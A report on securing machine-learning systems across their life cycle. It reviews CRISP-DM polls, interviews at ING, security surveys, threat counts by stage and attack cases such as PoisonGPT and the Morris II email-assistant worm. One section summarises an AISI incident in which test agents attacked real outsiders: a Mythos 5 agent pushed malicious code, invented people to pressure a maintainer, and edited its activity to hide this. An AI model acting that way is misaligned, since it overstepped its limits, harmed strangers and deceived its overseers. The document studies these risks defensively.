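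Visitors to the two sites chose whether to answer, so the 109 voters were not a random sample of data scientists. People who read a site about managing data science projects are more likely than most to know the name CRISP-DM, which raises the figure by an unknown amount. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share would probably lie only within about nine percentage points of the result. Data Science PM acknowledges that no definitive research exists on how often teams use each method.

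The answers are also weak evidence of what teams do. A team at the bank could honestly reply "CRISP-DM" because it cleans its data before it trains a model, even if it never wrote down the security requirements that are part of the first phase. William Vorhies, one of CRISP-DM's creators, has said that the process is so logical that it has become part of everyone's training. Students who got no instructions on how to run a data project followed phases similar to CRISP-DM's. The polls may therefore show mainly that CRISP-DM describes how people would work anyway.

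The last poll took place three years before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 5338, so the polls do not show whether anyone uses the newer standards.

### Seventeen people at ING

For *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* (2020), Haakman, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 17 employees of the international bank ING for about an hour each, asking them to go through a recent project stage by stage. The researchers, two of whom worked at ING, began with the head of a research team and found further interviewees through colleagues' recommendations, stopping when three interviews in a row added nothing new. Seven interviewees were data scientists, four were IT engineers, two advised on model risk, and none had a job title in information security.

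The researchers compared the answers with CRISP-DM, Microsoft's TDSP and the nine-stage workflow of Microsoft's product teams. They concluded that these process models were missing five stages.

| Stage | What people at ING do | Process models without it as a separate stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Request access to sensitive data and check that it represents the problem | CRISP-DM |
| Feasibility study | Decide with everyone concerned, after the first round of work, whether to go on | All three |
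| Documentation | Record the model's purpose, method, assumptions and limits, and have colleagues review the text | All three |
| Model risk assessment | Have an independent team challenge the model and check it against regulations | All three |
| Monitoring | Watch the model's inputs and outputs in use | CRISP-DM and TDSP |

"Overlooked" is a little too strong, since CRISP-DM has tasks for collecting data and planning monitoring, and TDSP has a checkpoint where a team may abandon the project. But people at ING spent enough time on these five activities to describe them as separate parts of a project.

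At ING, the feasibility study and the risk assessment are gates, and documentation supplies the evidence for the risk assessment. The interviews therefore support the view that checks belong at decisions, at least in a regulated company. ING had assessed the risk of its financial models long before it used machine learning, and staff described the assessment as mandatory.

However, the assessors mainly read documents. One IT manager said people spent 70% of their time writing Word files to explain that their code complied with the rules. Releasing a new version required at least new documents and a manual audit, which Haakman and colleagues consider incompatible with models that retrain automatically, such as the weekly fraud classifier in the example. At first, assessors also lacked the machine-learning knowledge to judge the models with confidence.

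Security came up mostly as part of ING's existing general rules. Data scientists trained models on internal computers with no outgoing internet connection. They could install software packages only from a private store of approved ones, and each dataset had a rating that determined how strictly the bank controlled it. These are good controls, but they would not stop the false customer reports in the example, which come from valid accounts.

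Testing was weaker. Staff were supposed to test models for correctness, security, fairness and interpretability, but the researchers saw automated tests only for correctness. Monitoring depended on dashboards that each team had built for itself.

None of the interviewees described a stage for retiring a model. The researchers presume that machine learning at ING was too new for any model to have reached that point. Both provisions on disposal in EN 304 223 are mandatory, but these interviews can't show whether anyone would follow them.

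These findings rest on what people at one bank said about their own work several years ago, and their accounts may be tidier than the work itself. When the researchers sent their findings to 19 people at ING, one read the paper thoroughly and agreed with it, but pointed out that ING had no standard method for developing machine-learning systems. The five stages are thus the researchers' summary of what different teams did, and no single team necessarily went through all of them.

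### Surveys of machine-learning security

ING's general rules might be typical of large banks. Like ING, most companies at the time probably had no automated security tests. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect machine-learning systems, detect attacks on them and respond. They considered both the engineers who build models and the staff who handle security incidents, and compared their position with what ordinary software teams can rely on.

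Incident staff already had procedures for software, but those procedures had not prepared them for models. An organisation that relies on its existing processes therefore has to add to them, as NIST does in its AI supplement.

A later study by Boenisch and colleagues, with 72 participants, found that practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they prioritized making the model work.

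Both studies date from before companies connected language models to their email, and before the British code and the European standard built on it. Newer research is narrower. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) builds on the earlier studies of 28 organisations and 72 participants. It reports interviews with professionals about attacks on machine learning and relates their concerns to their backgrounds in security, machine learning or privacy. Its hypotheses include that time, ethics, money, accuracy and speed affect whether organisations adopt security practices.

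Those hypotheses call for different responses from an organisation. If data scientists skip security checks because they have never heard of poisoning, training may fix it. If they skip them because the checks delay a release, they will still skip them after training, and the organisation needs a release gate or a budget for the checks.

*Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) is closer to the bank's own industry. It reports a survey of security officers, consultants and IT security specialists at financial institutions and consulting firms, with 14 complete responses. Even if those 14 people were a random sample, an answer that half of them chose could plausibly have the support of anywhere between a quarter and three-quarters of similar people. The researchers had already interviewed the same organisations, so agreement between the survey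 and the interviews is weak confirmation.

The subject also differs, because the respondents gave their views on using AI to gather information about attackers, including their worries about attacks on that AI. A security officer may distrust an AI tool that summarises threats without knowing who checks the labels in the fraud department's training data.

These studies can't show whether practice has improved since 2020. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same kinds of organisation the same questions again. Asking for evidence, such as the date of the last security test on a named model, would produce better answers than asking how concerned people feel.

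### Counting threats by stage

Foundjem and colleagues tried to find out which life-cycle stages attackers prefer, which would help organisations that can't check everything. Their list of 19 stages extends CRISP-DM and the ISO/IEC standards. They collected 93 threats, of which 26 came from MITRE's ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reports about harm involving AI) and 55 from research articles. They also searched public code repositories for security flaws. They report searching 854 repositories, but their breakdown of 834 from GitHub and 11 from a database of Python packages adds up to 845.

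The researchers name testing, inference (the use of the finished model), training and data collection as the most targeted stages. They based this ranking on a grid of 13 attacker tactics and seven stages. They searched the description of each tactic for words that indicate a stage and ticked the grid wherever they found a link. The table gives the number of ticks for each stage.

| Stage | Tactics linked to it, out of 13 |
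|---|---|
| Testing | 11 |
| Inference | 11 |
| Training | 10 |
| Data collection | 8 |
| Preprocessing | 5 |
| Feature engineering | 5 |
| Monitoring | 3 |

A tick means that attackers could use a tactic at that stage. The table doesn't count attacks, so more attacks using the tactics already ticked at each stage wouldn't change it. Some ticks are also debatable. The table links password theft only to data collection, although a stolen password would be at least as useful for replacing a model in the registry. The paper's summaries also disagree, since elsewhere it describes pre-training and inference as the most vulnerable stages.

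The 93 threats are no better as a sample of attacks. The 55 items from the literature are techniques that academics have written about, which a language model extracted from 300 articles drawn at random from 4,820. Many of the ATLAS cases are exercises by researchers or by a company's own testers, such as a Microsoft team that broke into its own Azure service. The 12 from the AI Incident Database include cases where nobody attacked a machine-learning system. In one, fraudsters cloned a company director's voice for a $35 million bank theft, and in another, someone stole $50 million from a cryptocurrency fund.

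The automatic extraction also needs care, because the paper describes one flaw, CVE-2024-3099, in three incompatible ways: as two models sharing a name in a registry, as a trick with web requests, and as an attack that swaps synonyms in a text.

An attack can be counted only after somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and publishes it. Evasion meets these conditions fairly easily, because researchers can test a public service from outside and write a paper about it. The bank's false reports would probably go unnoticed, and if the bank did find them, its lawyers would have reasons to keep quiet. The published counts would look much the same whether poisoning of companies' private training data was common or very rare.

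Foundjem and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they compare types of model. They counted 218 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and only 37 on small language models adapted from BERT. They then divided each count by an index of how widely people use the model, because popular models attract more attacks and more researchers. This moved the small models from fifth place to second. They make no such correction for life-cycle stages, and it is hard to see how they could, because nobody has measured how much testing or data collection goes on.

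Their collection also contains no attack on gradient-boosting models, which combine many small decision trees and which many companies use for tables of data such as payment records. The researchers explain that the usual mathematical attacks don't suit these models. But an attacker who uses false labels against a bank doesn't need that mathematics, so the gap reflects what academics study more than what fraudsters can do.

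The search for flaws in code gives a firmer result, with 834 recorded flaws in 86 repositories. The most frequent type let an attacker make a program crash or stop responding, and the largest source was TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library. Programmers fix flaws like these by installing updates, which supports relying mainly on ordinary software processes. But the search relied on finding standard flaw numbers in each project's public discussions. It would therefore miss flaws that a project never discusses, as well as poisoned datasets, which don't normally get such numbers.

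Any count also goes out of date quickly. The ATLAS edition used for these figures had 52 techniques, about half as many as Expel counted in August 2026.

### Incidents from data collection to operation

Individual cases show what attacks are possible and who noticed them, but not which stage attackers prefer. The table lists cases from Foundjem and colleagues' collection by the stage where each attack began. Some were demonstrations by researchers, and the last column separates these from real attacks.

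| Stage | Case | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Somebody uploaded altered copies of malicious files to VirusTotal, a service whose data security firms use to recognise malware | Real attack |
| Data collection | Researchers showed that an outsider could replace web content that a public dataset links to | Demonstration |
| Installing software | An attacker published a harmful package under the name of one that test versions of the PyTorch library needed | Real attack |
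| Choosing an outside model | Researchers edited an open language model to state a false fact and uploaded it to a model-sharing site (PoisonGPT) | Demonstration |
| Training | Attackers took over servers running Ray, a program that spreads computing work over many machines (ShadowRay) | Real attack |
| Operation | Researchers built a message that makes an AI email assistant pass it on to other people's assistants (Morris II) | Demonstration |

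The two real attacks on software and servers needed no knowledge of machine learning. In the December 2022 PyTorch attack, the installer checked the public package store first and fetched the attacker's version. ING's rule that staff may install only approved packages would have blocked that version. Anyone on the internet could reach the Ray servers without a password. The servers' owners needed a firewall and an up-to-date list of their computers, and assigning these controls to training rather than IT would have made little difference.

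In PoisonGPT, by contrast, the attack was in the model file itself. The researchers uploaded it under a name that closely resembled the original developer's, and it answered most questions normally. A bank that downloaded it would get a working assistant with one planted falsehood, which would hardly change its score on a routine accuracy test. Signature checks help if the bank knows whose signature to expect.

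Model files on sharing sites can also do harm before anyone uses the model. Pickle, a common Python format for saving models, lets a file contain commands that run when somebody loads it. Foundjem and colleagues list a flaw of this kind from 2025 in the loading of model parameters. Loading unknown files only on an isolated computer protects against the commands but does not remove behaviour planted in the model.

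The table's seven stages end at monitoring and don't include retirement, so the theft of an archive of old classifiers would have to go under another heading.

### A test that attacked outsiders

Evaluation was also missing from the table until a case in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. Staff gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

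On 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within an hour. Agents had acted against real people and organisations 19 times, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

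Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong in this way, as did one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates are less exact than they look because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages with accounts that others could reuse, and later agents found and used them.

Process models treat evaluation as the point where people check a model for danger, but in this incident the evaluation itself exposed outsiders to danger. The isolated test machines protected the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them, but nothing protected strangers on the internet. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, and the activity went on from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring caught it.

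The institute found several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Staff had not told the agents not to use the internet against people, because they assumed that trained models wouldn't need this instruction. The institute had also judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited the decision as models became more capable.

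AISI now requires a justification for internet access, is building monitoring that can block an action during a test, and is adding checks that each task can be solved as intended. It acknowledges that several of the attempts nearly succeeded, and that they were stopped by human vigilance rather than by a technical barrier that would reliably hold back a more capable agent. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious of the agent's code opened it only in an isolated environment.

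The test combined very capable models, disabled safeguards and a hard task, so it is weak evidence of how often a support assistant would behave like this. But the bank would face a simpler version of the same problem. If its testers send the assistant emails with hidden instructions while it is connected to the live mail system, and it obeys one, it will send real account details to a real address, which is the kind of leak the test was meant to prevent. The testers should use invented customers and a mail server that stores outgoing messages without delivering them, and somebody else should check that setup before the first run.

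### Comparing organisations with and without the controls

None of these polls, interviews or incident collections compares outcomes at organisations that check every stage with outcomes at those that don't. The nearest experiments measured team performance and response time. Data Science PM describes a 2017 experiment by Saltz, Shamshurin and Crowston in which student teams trained to use CRISP-DM performed better than teams using other methods, although they were the last to start coding. The experiment didn't include attacks on the students' models. Foundjem and colleagues tested their own system for ranking alerts with 16 security analysts over two weeks, and the average time before an analyst acted on an alert fell from 37 minutes to 28. This doesn't show how many attacks the controls would have prevented.

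A simple comparison of organisations that adopted EN 304 223 with those that didn't would be misleading, since the adopters were probably more careful to begin with. Counts of reported incidents would also be misleading. An organisation that starts checking its data and reading its logs will find attacks it used to miss, so it will report more incidents even though its security has improved.

Real attacks may also be too rare for researchers to measure whether controls reduce them. Suppose one organisation in fifty suffers a serious attack on a model each year, and good controls would halve that rate. Researchers would need roughly 2,300 organisations with the controls and 2,300 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year.

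Researchers could test the controls with far fewer organisations by planting the attacks themselves. With the organisations' consent, outside testers would put the same false labels, altered model file and hidden instructions into a copy of each one's systems, without telling staff when. If the attacks succeeded at 60% of organisations without the controls and 30% of those with them, about 42 organisations in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would assign the groups at random, perhaps by letting half of the volunteers introduce the controls a year later than the rest.

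To decide between the views, the study would need another group that spent the same amount on its existing change control, supplier review and incident response. The difference between two groups that both spent money would probably be smaller, and detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 20% would take about 290 organisations in each group. A bank supervisor or a large insurer might be able to recruit that many. The study should also record the hours each organisation spent and how many honest customers its checks delayed, because a control that stops every planted attack may still cost more than the fraud.
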